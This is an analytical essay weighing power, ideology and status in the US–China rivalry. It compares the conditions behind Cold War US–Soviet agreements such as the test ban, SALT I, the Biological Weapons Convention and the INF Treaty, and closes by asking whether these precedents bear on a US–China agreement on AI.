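Status, a state's recognised rank among other states, gives governments a different reason to compete. In the Belfer Center's *Prestige Matters* (2010), Deborah Welch Larson and Alexei Shevchenko use social psychology to argue that China and Russia take on more responsibility abroad when they expect it to raise their standing. A review published by Air University lists the strategies they describe: copying the leading group in the hope of joining it, trying to beat it, or finding something else to be admired for. Xi's talk of a Chinese path to modernity looks like the third strategy.

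In the 1990s the United States made entry to bodies such as the World Trade Organization depend on progress towards democracy and free markets, which frustrated China and Russia. Larson and Shevchenko expect both countries to behave better if the United States holds summits and regular high-level talks with them and makes fewer humiliating public demands.

In *The Ideological Origins of Great Power Politics, 1789–1989* (reviewed in Redd 2007), the political scientist Mark Haas argues that the further apart two leaderships are in ideology, the more each sees the other as a danger to its country and to its own hold on power. John Owen, another political scientist, has found that governments tend to impose regimes on other countries in waves, when rival ideologies are competing across a region.

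Aaron Friedberg of Princeton thinks power and ideology both matter. In an essay excerpted as RealClearWorld's *U.S.-China* (2011), he traced the rivalry to the shifting balance of power and to the countries' "very different domestic political regimes". He thought Americans could learn to live with a democratic China as the strongest power in East Asia, as Britain once accepted the rise of the United States. Mearsheimer predicts that Americans would not accept this. Nobody can test either prediction directly, but in some past cases power and ideology would have led to different outcomes.

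### Two communist allies fall out

A shared communist ideology did not keep China and the Soviet Union together. They signed an alliance in 1950, and Soviet pilots fought on the Chinese side in Korea. But in 1960 Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin's successor, recalled the Soviet experts working in China. By March 1969, according to Defense Priorities' *Assessing the China-Russia Quasi-Alliance* (2026), the two countries were on the brink of war.

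Lorenz Lüthi's book *The Sino-Soviet Split* blames the break between China and the Soviet Union mostly on ideology rather than power. Mao was becoming more radical just as Khrushchev was becoming more pragmatic, and they disagreed about how to build socialism, whether to denounce Stalin and how to deal with the West. In a roundtable on the book (Xia, Mastny and colleagues, 2008, *H-Diplo Roundtable Reviews*), Mastny found it convincing that Mao's beliefs and domestic needs had mattered more to him than China's security. A government that cared only about the balance of power would have kept its strongest ally while the United States was hostile, but Mao quarrelled with both superpowers at once.

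Other historians give status a larger role. Sergey Radchenko argued in a Wilson Center talk, *Two Suns in the Heavens*, that "unequal treatment" of the Chinese was the main irritant and fuelled the ideological quarrel. Khrushchev thought the inequality was fair, because the Soviet Union was the first communist state, had helped to defeat Germany and led in technology. Xia pointed out that the Soviet Union had helped to design the postwar order and could negotiate with Washington as a great power. China was outside the United Nations and under Western embargoes, so it had less to lose from confrontation. *The Causes of the Sino-Soviet Split*, a survey of Russian and Western scholarship, concludes that no single cause explains the break.

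The Sino-Soviet split is poor evidence that ideology doesn't matter. A creed that allows only one correct interpretation gives its followers another thing to fight over, as Yugoslavia's communists had already found. But the split also shows how hard it is to test a theory like Haas's. If two communist parties count as ideologically distant once they quarrel, it is difficult to imagine a quarrel that would count against the theory.

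### Nixon in Beijing

When Richard Nixon visited China in February 1972, the American and Chinese governments were very far apart in ideology. Nixon had built his career on anti-communism, and China was still in the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign to purge the country of capitalist and traditional influences. But both governments feared the Soviet Union, and power explains their cooperation far better than ideology does.

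In *Frenemies*, Haas argues that shared threats push ideological enemies together while ideology pulls them apart. Which effect is stronger depends partly on how vulnerable each regime is to ideological change at home. One chapter, *A Tipping-Point Frenemy Alliance*, examines why the United States and China took until 1979 to form an alliance against Moscow. They opened full diplomatic relations that January, after Mao had died and Deng had begun to reform the economy, so the timing is consistent with his argument.

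The Watergate scandal, which drove Nixon from office in 1974, also delayed US recognition of the government in Beijing, as did the need to stop recognising the one in Taiwan first. Ideology may explain part of the delay, but it didn't keep the two governments apart when both felt threatened.

### Who sides with whom now

In an ideological rivalry, we would expect governments to choose their partners by political system. Vietnam is a useful test because it is ruled by a communist party, as China is, but fought a border war with China in 1979. When President Biden visited Hanoi in September 2023, the United States and Vietnam announced a "comprehensive strategic partnership". Vietnam reserves that rank for a handful of countries, according to Diễn Đàn's *Taiwan Is the New Berlin*. Some observers still expect Hanoi to side with Beijing eventually, because they think the Vietnamese party needs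 Chinese support to stay in power. The Diplomat's *What Role Does Ideology Play in Vietnam's Foreign Policy?* (2023) counters this by citing Washington's respect for the party's authority and its long habit of playing down ideology with important partners.

Vietnam hasn't joined an American camp either. Xinru Ma and David Kang argue in *Why Vietnam Is Not Balancing China* that Hanoi and Beijing know each other well enough to manage their disputes, so Vietnam sees little need to move closer to Washington. In *Geopolitical Chessboard*, Lê and Trần (2026) advise the United States to support Vietnam's neutrality. Parameswaran (2026) describes Southeast Asia as a testbed for "multialignment", in which countries keep loose partnerships with several powers.

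Political systems do affect what Vietnam wants from each power. Sheena Chestnut Greitens and Isaac Kardon describe Vietnam's mixture of American and Chinese security cooperation as "security hybridization". They summarise their 2025 *International Security* article on the subject in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Does China's Growing Security Outreach Matter?*. American officials work with Vietnam's defence ministry and coast guard, largely to counter Chinese activity in the South China Sea. Chinese officials work with its internal security services, including on how to prevent "color revolutions", and meet them more often and at a higher level than American officials meet anyone in the Vietnamese government.

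Vietnam isn't the only country that gets security help from both Washington and Beijing. Greitens and Kardon (2024), in *Playing Both Sides of the U.S.-Chinese Rivalry*, report that Hungary, a member of NATO, agreed to cooperate with China on policing and counterterrorism. In the Cold War, Washington and Moscow each gave their clients both external and internal security. Neither Washington nor Beijing can now insist on being the only supplier, because the United States is strong on external security and weak on internal security, while China is the reverse. The United States is at a particular disadvantage with one-party states, since close ties with powerful democracies tend to bring pressure for political freedom. Vietnam's rulers can therefore share Beijing's fear of Western political influence and still want American help at sea. But some countries that take Chinese help are weak states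 whose leaders only want safer streets.

China's most important partner, Russia, hasn't been communist since 1991. Power seems to explain the partnership, since both governments want to limit American influence. The Asan Forum's *The Case of Sino-Russian Relations in the US Shadow* describes Washington as a constant influence on the relationship. Ideological closeness could also explain it, because both are autocracies that fear popular uprisings. But China and Russia announced a strategic partnership in 1996 and called for a "multipolar world" in 1997, when Russia under Boris Yeltsin still held competitive elections. Concern about American dominance brought them together before their politics became so alike.

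### When Washington dropped the ideological language

The closest thing to a natural experiment, in which one possible cause changes and the others don't, began in 2025, when the Trump administration stopped describing the rivalry as a contest between democracy and autocracy. If that idea had been driving American policy, much of the rivalry should have faded with it. The table compares what had eased by late 2026 with what continued. Much of the evidence comes from Swaine, writing in October 2026.

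| Part of the rivalry | What eased | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aims | The Pentagon disowned regime change and said it did not want to "humiliate" China | It still wanted a "favorable" balance of power in Asia |
| Diplomacy | Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and Xi visited Washington in September | The two governments had no public plan linking political promises to limits that each could check |
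| Trade | They replaced a tariff war with a truce and new trade deals | Tariffs and investment controls remained |
| Technology | Washington agreed to sell China an advanced Nvidia chip | It kept many other restrictions on technology |
| Military | The 2026 defence strategy avoided naming Taiwan | The United States kept preparing to defend the island chain that includes Taiwan, and kept building up its forces and alliances |

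The tariff war came after the change of language. In April 2025 the new administration raised its tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 per cent, far higher than anything Biden had imposed across the board. Dropping the talk of democracy did not make trade conflict less likely. After a November summit in Shenzhen, Brands called great-power competition "unrelenting" in AEI's *A Summit That Distracted from Global Conflict's Future* (2026).

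This is good evidence that the military and technological contest can continue without a president who calls it a struggle between political systems. It can't show that ideology has no effect, because official language is a poor measure of what people believe. Many members of Congress and defence officials still see the Chinese Communist Party as the problem. Warships and alliances also take years to build, so some of what continued in 2026 resulted from decisions made under Biden or earlier.

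The easing is just as hard to explain. Trump likes making deals, and during the tariff war China had shown that it could hurt American factories by withholding rare earths, the metals used in magnets and many electronic parts. Either could have led to the truce even if Trump had kept talking about democracy. Also, only the United States changed its language, and that change may last only until the next presidential election. A real test of ideology's role would require both governments to stop fearing each other's political systems for long enough to affect their military planning.

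### Being treated as an equal

Governments have bargained over status in precise words. In May 1972, three months after his trip to Beijing, Nixon went to Moscow and signed a declaration of "basic principles" with the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev. According to American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy*, the Soviet side drafted it and the Americans accepted it without significant changes. In the text reproduced by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the two governments recognised each other's security interests "based on the principle of equality" and renounced attempts to gain "unilateral advantage". According to a summary titled *Basic Principles of Relations Between the USA and the USSR*, they also agreed that differences in ideology were no obstacle to normal relations.

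In 1973 Georgi Arbatov, a leading Soviet specialist on the United States, explained why these phrases mattered by contrasting them with the American "dogma" that the United States had to have military superiority (*Arbatov on Soviet-American Relations*). Brezhnev wanted much more than a declaration. According to the Kennan Institute, on a boar hunt with Henry Kissinger at Zavidovo, outside Moscow, he suggested that their two countries run the world together.

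Radchenko (2024), in *Detente*, argues that Nixon's visit to Beijing convinced Brezhnev that he needed to deal with the United States. Brezhnev hosted Nixon even though the Americans were still fighting communists in Vietnam. According to Air University's review of his book *To Run the World*, Radchenko thinks the Soviet search for recognition as an equal explains more of the Cold War than ideology does. But Soviet leaders also wanted other communists to recognise them as leaders of a world movement. *The Soviet Search for Recognition as a Superpower* (Texas National Security Review, 2024) describes how these ambitions clashed. Soviet leaders supported revolutionaries in poor countries to keep their place in the communist movement, and this brought them into conflict with the United States, the only country that could confirm them as a superpower.

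China has less of this problem, because no worldwide movement expects it to lead a revolution. But it does have an audience among developing countries, which affects the kind of recognition it wants. Trump called his October 2025 meeting with Xi in South Korea a "G2", as if the two countries formed a club like the G7. The idea dates from the 2000s, and Premier Wen Jiabao told Barack Obama in 2009 that China did not agree with it. A G2 offers China equality with the United States, but it is awkward for a government that tells poorer countries it opposes domination by great powers.

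Beijing proposed its own formula, "constructive strategic stability", and both leaders endorsed it at the May 2026 summit. "Strategic stability" is a term from US–Soviet nuclear diplomacy, where it meant that neither side would gain from striking first, so the formula puts China in the place the Soviet Union once held. In Washington that September, Xi said that the "Thucydides Trap can be overcome" (Kaiser 2026, *The China We Want to See*).

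Kaiser warns that a pleasing description of China can distract Americans from the real China. In 1943 Franklin Roosevelt told Chiang Kai-shek that China should take its place among the "Big Four" powers, although American officials were reporting that Chiang's government was weak and corrupt. Six years later Chiang had lost the mainland, and recognition as a great power had not made China the stable partner Roosevelt wanted.

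The 1972 declaration also disappointed people, since both superpowers kept seeking advantages in the Middle East and Africa. Larson and Shevchenko have better evidence from the years after 2001, when China supported American counterterrorism and hosted talks on North Korea's nuclear programme while George W. Bush gave it summits and strategic dialogues. Recognition probably makes a government more willing to negotiate. But status is harder to share than Larson and Shevchenko suggest, because an American president who treats China as an equal gives up some of the United States' claim to be first.

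### Ideology as an amplifier

Many people who study the rivalry see more than one cause. Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Russia, builds his university course *A New Cold War* (2026) around the interaction of power, regime types and leaders. The combined explanation that best fits the cases is that growing Chinese power started the rivalry and ideology has made it worse.

The order of events is the best reason to think that power came first. China has been a one-party communist state since 1949. The United States worked with it against Moscow in the 1970s and 1980s, and kept trading with it after soldiers killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Mearsheimer complains that four presidents in a row helped China grow richer. China's form of government stayed much the same while relations went from partnership to rivalry, so it alone can't explain the change. Chinese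 power grew enormously over the same period. The argument is incomplete because Xi has tightened the Party's control since 2012 and widened the ideological gap, but American worries about China's military and trade began earlier.

Ideology affects how much a given amount of power frightens people. British submarines carry enough nuclear missiles to destroy many American cities, but hardly any Americans worry about them. A government that distrusts its rival's political system is more likely to assume the worst about an ambiguous action, such as moving an aircraft carrier.

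Measures that protect a regime at home can start a security dilemma abroad. A 2022 article by Margaret Pearson, Meg Rithmire and Kellee Tsai, summarised in the Fairbank Center's *Foreign Relations and Security*, describes how, as the Communist Party extended its control over Chinese companies, foreign governments became suspicious of them and restricted them. The restrictions made the Party feel less secure, so it put even more emphasis on security. This cycle would not have begun without the Party's determination to protect its own political system, though it could occur without anyone wanting to spread theirs.

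Leaders can also use an ideology to raise support for a contest that began for other reasons. The Belfer Center's case file includes the rivalry between Sweden and the Hapsburgs, the Catholic dynasty that dominated central Europe in the early seventeenth century. Sweden's King Gustavus Adolphus went to war in 1630 mainly because Hapsburg forces were approaching the Baltic, but he presented himself as the champion of Protestantism and raised money across Europe. Catholic France also supported him, because it wanted to weaken the Hapsburgs. Religion helped him fight on a much larger scale, and Sweden took on the Protestant cause as its own. Truman's appeal for Greece and Turkey worked in a similar way.

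If ideology amplifies rivalry, a rising democracy should cause friction with the United States but less fear than a rising authoritarian state. Japan in the 1980s fits this fairly well. Americans worried that it would overtake them in electronics, and in 1987 Washington put 100 per cent tariffs on some Japanese goods in a dispute over computer chips. The quarrel stayed commercial, and neither side prepared for war. But Japan was also an ally with American troops on its territory and about half the population of the United States, so democracy was one of several reasons for the restraint.

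A democratic China would be far larger than Japan and wouldn't depend on American protection, so Mearsheimer is probably right that it would still compete with the United States for influence in Asia. It might well claim Taiwan too, because Chinese nationalists regard the island as sacred territory whatever they think of communism. But its leaders wouldn't need to worry about the example of Taiwan's elections, and people in Taiwan would have less reason to fear being governed from Beijing.

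## What did US–Soviet cooperation against shared catastrophe rest on?

While their rivalry continued, the United States and the Soviet Union made several agreements to prevent disasters that would have hit them both, which can be called survival cooperation. These agreements differed greatly in what they required of the two governments, though people who cite them as a precedent tend to treat them as a single achievement. Most required little sacrifice and let no inspectors into either country. The main exception came in 1987, when Moscow agreed to let Americans inspect its missile bases, and by then the Soviet leadership had begun to change its ideology.

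### The hotline and the test ban

In October 1962, the discovery of Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war. During the crisis, one 3,000-word message from Khrushchev took more than 12 hours to process, and a second arrived in the meantime, according to Maranzani (2013). The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct line, known as the hotline.

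The hotline agreement, a *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), required neither side to reveal much. The hotline carried typed messages by telegraph through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. Each government supplied teleprinters for its own alphabet and made the code tapes for the messages it would send, so neither had to share the ciphers it used elsewhere. Neither gave up any weapons, and the agreement needed no verification, meaning a way for each side to check that the other was complying. Washington used the hotline during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war to stop Moscow from misreading the movements of American warships.

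The test ban was much harder to negotiate. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958 (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003), and people around the world feared the fallout. From 1958 the three governments tried to negotiate a ban on all tests. A test in the air leaves radioactive debris that other countries can detect from far away, but a small underground test can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. Scientists from East and West concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of tremors that might have been tests.

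The two governments then haggled over the number of inspection visits. Washington had asked for 12 to 20 a year and came down to eight to ten. In December 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three, apparently believing that an American negotiator had hinted at accepting two to four. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) replied that the negotiator had mentioned only eight to ten. He offered precautions against spying on the way to the sites and admitted he did not fully understand why inspection troubled Khrushchev so much. Burr and Montford report that Kennedy was willing to consider six visits or even five, but the Soviets would not go above three.

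By the time the American envoy Averell Harriman reached Moscow in July 1963, Khrushchev was refusing even one inspection. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev compared American promises not to spy to a cat's promise to eat only the mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room to watch the cat. Khrushchev answered that it would eat the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

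Khrushchev's suspicion of inspection had some basis. According to Burr and Montford, Eisenhower had seen it partly as a way to open Soviet society to "qualified observers". Khrushchev also had a weakness to hide, writing in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

The negotiators solved the problem by leaving out underground tests. The treaty they signed on 5 August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor from outside the other's territory. It greatly reduced fallout, but the superpowers kept improving their warheads through underground tests. Some of those tests leaked radioactive material, and the two governments tacitly agreed not to publicise the leaks, according to Beyond Nuclear's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty 50 Years Later*.

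The Cuban crisis had made both leaders more eager for an agreement, and Kennedy improved the mood with a conciliatory speech in June. But Harriman thought Khrushchev's main concern was his quarrel with the Chinese communists. In a telegram quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks, he wrote that Khrushchev hoped to isolate China by getting as many countries as possible to sign. A dispute within communism thus helped produce an agreement with two capitalist governments.

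### Keeping other countries from getting the bomb

Kennedy warned in March 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. He worried most about China, while the Soviets worried most about West Germany and an American plan for a fleet of nuclear-armed ships that NATO members would operate jointly.

China tested its first bomb in 1964, and Washington later dropped the plan for the fleet. In July 1968 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they were not diverting material from their reactors. Countries that already had the weapons promised not to pass them on and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

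Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the superpowers gave up the option of supplying nuclear weapons to their allies, but other countries made most of the sacrifices and accepted nearly all the inspections. The treaty required no inspections in the Soviet Union or the United States. This helps explain how the two governments agreed to it in 1968, a bad year for their relations, when American troops were fighting in Vietnam. Soviet tanks entered Prague seven weeks after the signing, and the US Senate put off ratification until 1969, but the treaty survived because both superpowers still wanted to keep the number of nuclear states small.

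### Counting launchers from space

In May 1972, Nixon and Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow that limited the superpowers' own forces. The first, known as SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The second, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, allowed each country to defend only two sites against missiles, with at most 100 interceptors at each.

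Limiting missile defences made sense because a country that expected its enemy to shoot down most of its missiles would build more, and might be tempted to fire first in a crisis. By giving up a national defence, each government left its own people exposed to the other's missiles. That was a real sacrifice, although neither side had a defence that worked well. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and military advantage at the same time. For example, it did not limit the placing of multiple warheads on a single missile, a technology in which the United States was ahead.

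Under SALT I, each side used its own satellites and other equipment to check compliance, and promised not to interfere with the other's. Missile silos are large and don't move, so satellites could count them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) compares SALT I with a similar American proposal from 1964, which would have frozen the numbers of missiles and bombers under on-site inspection. Moscow rejected inspection, and American officials privately decided they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own factories either. Coe and Vaynman argue that better satellites made agreement possible in 1972. Satellites could see launchers but couldn't reliably count the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited launchers instead.

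Satellites are only part of the explanation, because American ones had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960. The balance of forces had also changed. In 1964 the United States had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, so a freeze would have kept the Soviets behind. By 1972 the two sides had reached parity, or rough equality in the capability that an agreement would limit. The Soviets had more land-based launchers, while the Americans had more warheads and bombers.

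Both governments wanted to reduce tension, even though Nixon had ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours earlier that month. Soviet leaders justified such agreements with the doctrine of "peaceful coexistence", under which the struggle between capitalism and socialism would continue without war.

In 1983 American satellites found a large radar in Siberia, at a site where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. Moscow admitted this serious violation in 1989, and the treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. An article in War on the Rocks argues that people often misunderstand how violations affect arms agreements, and this treaty's survival is a good example.

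### Smallpox and germ weapons

The campaign against smallpox was the most successful case of cooperation and one of the easiest politically. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, asked the World Health Organization to eradicate the disease. The Soviet Union had eliminated smallpox at home but still had hundreds of imported cases a year, according to Manela's *A Pox on Your Narrative*. The United States was then backing a campaign against malaria and showed little interest until 1965, by which time the malaria campaign was failing and the Vietnam War was damaging America's image in poor countries.

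When the full smallpox campaign began in 1967, the disease was killing about two million people a year. The United States provided much of the money and the Soviet Union most of the vaccine. Ten years later smallpox was gone. Competition for influence in poor countries helped, because both governments wanted the credit. Neither gave up anything of military value, and neither could gain by cheating, because a country that held back vaccine would only have kept the disease alive. CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication*, a joint study with Brookings, examines the campaign for lessons about US–China cooperation, but the campaign is a poor guide to agreements that a government could gain from breaking.

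Members of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 promised never to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons. Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969, after his advisers concluded that the country did not need it, so the United States gave up little by joining. The convention required no inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

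The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its germ weapons programme. From the early 1970s it built up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that looked civilian, and tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme there and in military laboratories. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which officials blamed on bad meat. Western governments suspected a breach but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992.

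Smallpox was one of the diseases the programme worked on. In *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks*, Sandakhchiev recalled that while research centres in Moscow and Atlanta supported the eradication campaign, the two countries suspected each other of using such research for weapons. He was well placed to know because he directed Vector, a Siberian institute in Biopreparat.

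Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have corrected him, but they would also have exposed vaccine factories and biodefence research. Coe and Vaynman cite a history of the Soviet programme which found that the United States opposed stronger monitoring in 1991, even after discovering the Soviet breach, mainly to protect its own biodefence work.

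### Why inspectors are hard to let in

Coe and Vaynman ask why a country would refuse to let an enemy check that it is keeping an arms agreement. Arms races are expensive, so two enemies could usually both do better by agreeing on the balance of power that the race would produce and saving the money. Each fears that the other will cheat, but a country can prove that it isn't cheating by allowing inspections.

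On one account, arms inspections reveal more than whether a country is complying. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also show the inspectors how to attack it. The inspecting side needs enough access to rule out cheating, but too much access gives it an advantage that it may prefer to use instead of keeping the deal. An agreement is possible only if some level of access satisfies both governments.

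In their model, one state can arm in secret while the other watches. Each attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*, and monitoring detects an unfinished attempt with probability *τ*. Without inspectors, a deal can deter cheating if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

*S* is the value the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war. *G* is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapon than after losing the deal, and *δ* is slightly less than 1 because later rewards are worth less than immediate ones. The term in square brackets is the chance that the other side finds out, either because the cheat finishes the weapon and reveals it or because monitoring detects the work first. So the left-hand side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right-hand side is the expected gain.

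Inspectors raise *τ*, which makes cheating less attractive. A deal therefore needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that it exposes too many other secrets. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, no deal will work.

The model also implies that a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, if inspections revealed only whether a country was keeping the agreement. Distrust between capitalists and communists would then not be enough to prevent a deal, but an ideology could still prevent one if it gave a government more to hide.

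Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is the clearest example of a government that resisted inspections to hide something other than weapons. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that guarded him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. He refused access that might have shown he had no such weapons because information about his security could have got him killed.

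The theory also explains why the great powers limited large warships between the world wars but not aircraft. A battleship takes years to build and is almost impossible to hide. A factory making civilian planes could switch to making bombers, so a limit on aircraft would have needed inspectors. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would reveal how short it was of military supplies, which the head of its navy ministry called the "bareness of the cupboard".

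One weakness of the theory is that much of the evidence for the danger of inspections comes from officials' statements. Officials who dislike an agreement have a reason to exaggerate the danger, and Soviet leaders eventually decided that their own generals had done so.

### Which conditions mattered

The table compares the agreements by five conditions that might have made them possible. It includes the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated both countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

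| Agreement | Frightening crisis | Parity | Government control of the technology | Checks that exposed few other secrets | Low cost to each side's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Cuba | Not needed | Yes | No checks needed | Yes |
| Test ban, 1963 | Cuba | No, the US was ahead | Yes | Yes, from outside | Yes, underground tests continued |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | None recent | Not needed | Mostly | Yes, inspectors went elsewhere | Yes |
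| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | None recent | Yes | Yes | Yes, by satellite | Moderate |
| Smallpox campaign, 1967–77 | No | Not needed | Mostly | Little to check | Yes |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No | Unclear | Partly | No checks at all | For the US, yes |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Fear of surprise attack | Equal limit of zero | Yes | Yes, after redesign | No, Moscow cut far more |

The Cuban missile crisis helped bring about the partial test ban of 1963, but a crisis was not essential to cooperation. Test ban talks had started four years before the crisis, which did not persuade Khrushchev to accept enough inspections for a full ban. The superpowers also signed the 1972 agreements without a comparable scare. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, doubts that Cold War false alarms, in which technical faults or human errors suggested an attack was coming,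 made governments much more willing to limit arms.

Parity mattered mainly when the two sides limited their own forces. A freeze locks in the existing ranking, so the country that is behind has a reason to refuse it. The two sides did not need to be equal to cooperate on stopping fallout or keeping the bomb from West Germany.

Governments owned the missiles and test sites in every case of nuclear arms control, so it is difficult to say how much government control mattered. It meant that no private company could break SALT I by building its own silos, but it did not stop the Soviet government from cheating on biological weapons.

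The best-supported condition for cooperation is that the two sides could check compliance without exposing much else, or that the agreement needed little checking. This held for every agreement in the table except the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union broke on an enormous scale. In nearly as many agreements, the two sides gave up only things they could do without, which should temper claims about how far they overcame their differences.

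### Did ideology stand in the way?

The United States and the Soviet Union both still held universalist ideologies when they signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963 and SALT I in 1972. Khrushchev expected communism to triumph, and Brezhnev went on arming revolutionaries after he signed SALT I. Expecting the enemy's defeat did not rule out cooperation against shared catastrophe, because a government that expects to win in the long run still has to avoid a nuclear war in the meantime.

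Moscow refused intrusive inspection on its own territory, and ideology explains only part of that refusal. A 1963 US government paper, cited by Coe and Vaynman, concluded that the main Soviet concern was military, because inspectors might help the United States choose targets. The paper's second explanation was a "fundamental objection" to any rival authority on Soviet soil, which is closer to ideology because the Communist Party claimed the right to control all political life.

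But the Soviets were willing to accept some kinds of inspection. In 1959 they agreed to it in Antarctica, where they had no military secrets to protect. At the meeting where Khrushchev compared American inspectors to a cat, he also offered to exchange observers at railway junctions, airfields and ports to guard against surprise attack. Harriman asked whether this would include missile bases, and Khrushchev said no.

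The INF Treaty allowed inspectors to visit bases at short notice, watch the missiles being destroyed and monitor the gates of one factory in each country. It was the first US–Soviet agreement with extensive inspections of this kind, according to the State Department history *Milestones*. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to History News Network.

Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985. The following year, the Party's new programme stopped defining peaceful coexistence as a form of class struggle, and Gorbachev began to argue that human survival came before the interests of any class. The timing fits the idea that ideology had been the obstacle, but much else changed in those years. A good explanation has to account for why Moscow accepted in 1987 what it had rejected in 1983.

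The military explanation accounts well for why Gorbachev wanted a treaty. In response to new Soviet missiles, the United States began deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany in 1983. Gorbachev told The Moscow Times (2012) that they could reach Moscow within five minutes, which was "like holding a gun to our head". But the military explanation doesn't account for why he agreed to inspections, since his predecessors faced the same missiles.

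Economic strain has a similar limitation as an explanation. The CIA put Soviet military spending at 11 to 13 per cent of national output in 1978, and independent scholars put it at 15 to 17 per cent in the late 1980s. The burden was growing, but it was already very heavy when Brezhnev was refusing inspectors. An economic crisis might force a leader to accept inspections to get a deal, but it is less likely to make him ask for more inspections than his opponent wants, as Gorbachev's negotiators did.

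Coe and Vaynman emphasise the design of the inspections. In the early 1980s the Americans proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", partly because they expected Moscow to refuse. When agreement became likely, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors could visit secret American factories. Some called the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because the Soviets could in theory have demanded to see the plant that made the cereal. The CIA recommended no inspections at all.

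The Soviet Union made the SS-20, a banned missile, in the same factory as the SS-25, which it was allowed to keep. The two missiles had the same first stage but second stages of different sizes. To tell them apart, American engineers developed a scanner, similar to an X-ray machine, that could measure the second stage inside a closed canister without revealing much else about the missile.

This design probably made the treaty easier to finish, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Moscow was willing to go further than the design required. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) reports that the Soviets surprised the Americans by accepting a March 1987 "any time and place" proposal. They also offered to let inspectors inside missile factories, when Washington was asking only to watch the gates.

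Soviet leaders had become more willing to let inspectors see their country's weaknesses. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the General Staff, objected that inspections of conventional forces in Europe would expose how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were. The civilian leaders overruled him. Foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze later wrote that opposition to inspections had basically been "an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies". Gorbachev was already encouraging newspapers to report waste and incompetence at home, and inspections would help him control the generals.

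Vaynman had already offered another explanation, based on political upheaval, in her 2014 dissertation, *Enemies in Agreement*. In her book of the same name, summarised by New Books Network (2026), she argues that new leaders or domestic unrest can open the way to arms control. According to the dissertation's abstract, even very hostile states become more willing to risk an agreement when a rival's intentions become less certain. This fits the American side well, because Reagan had called the Soviet Union an evil empire only two years before Gorbachev took over. But the Soviet Union had also changed leaders in 1982 and 1984 without accepting inspections, so what the new leader believed must have mattered too.

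Gorbachev changed Soviet doctrine, secrecy and military policy within about three years, so nobody can measure the effect of each change separately. His greater openness explains the inspections more directly than the change in doctrine does. A government can stop claiming its system is right for everyone and still keep secrets from a rival. Russia gave up communism in 1991, but its defence ministry has never let foreign inspectors into its main military biology laboratories.

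## Does a less ideological rivalry make agreement on AI easier?

US–Soviet cooperation suggests a hopeful argument about AI. The United States and the Soviet Union each thought its political system was right for all humanity, yet they made agreements to avoid a shared catastrophe. The United States and China disagree less about how other countries should govern themselves, so agreeing on AI should be easier for them than agreeing on nuclear weapons was for Washington and Moscow.

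The evidence for this argument partly undermines its conclusion. Kennedy and Khrushchev signed a test ban while each expected the other's system to fail. If ideology didn't stop them, having less of it won't make agreement much easier. But ideology probably did prevent agreement sometimes, since it added to Moscow's military reasons for refusing inspectors.

The claim that the US–China rivalry is less ideological is better supported. In 2026, neither government had a policy of converting the world to its own system. But the Chinese Communist Party still feared the American example, and such fear can also obstruct an agreement.

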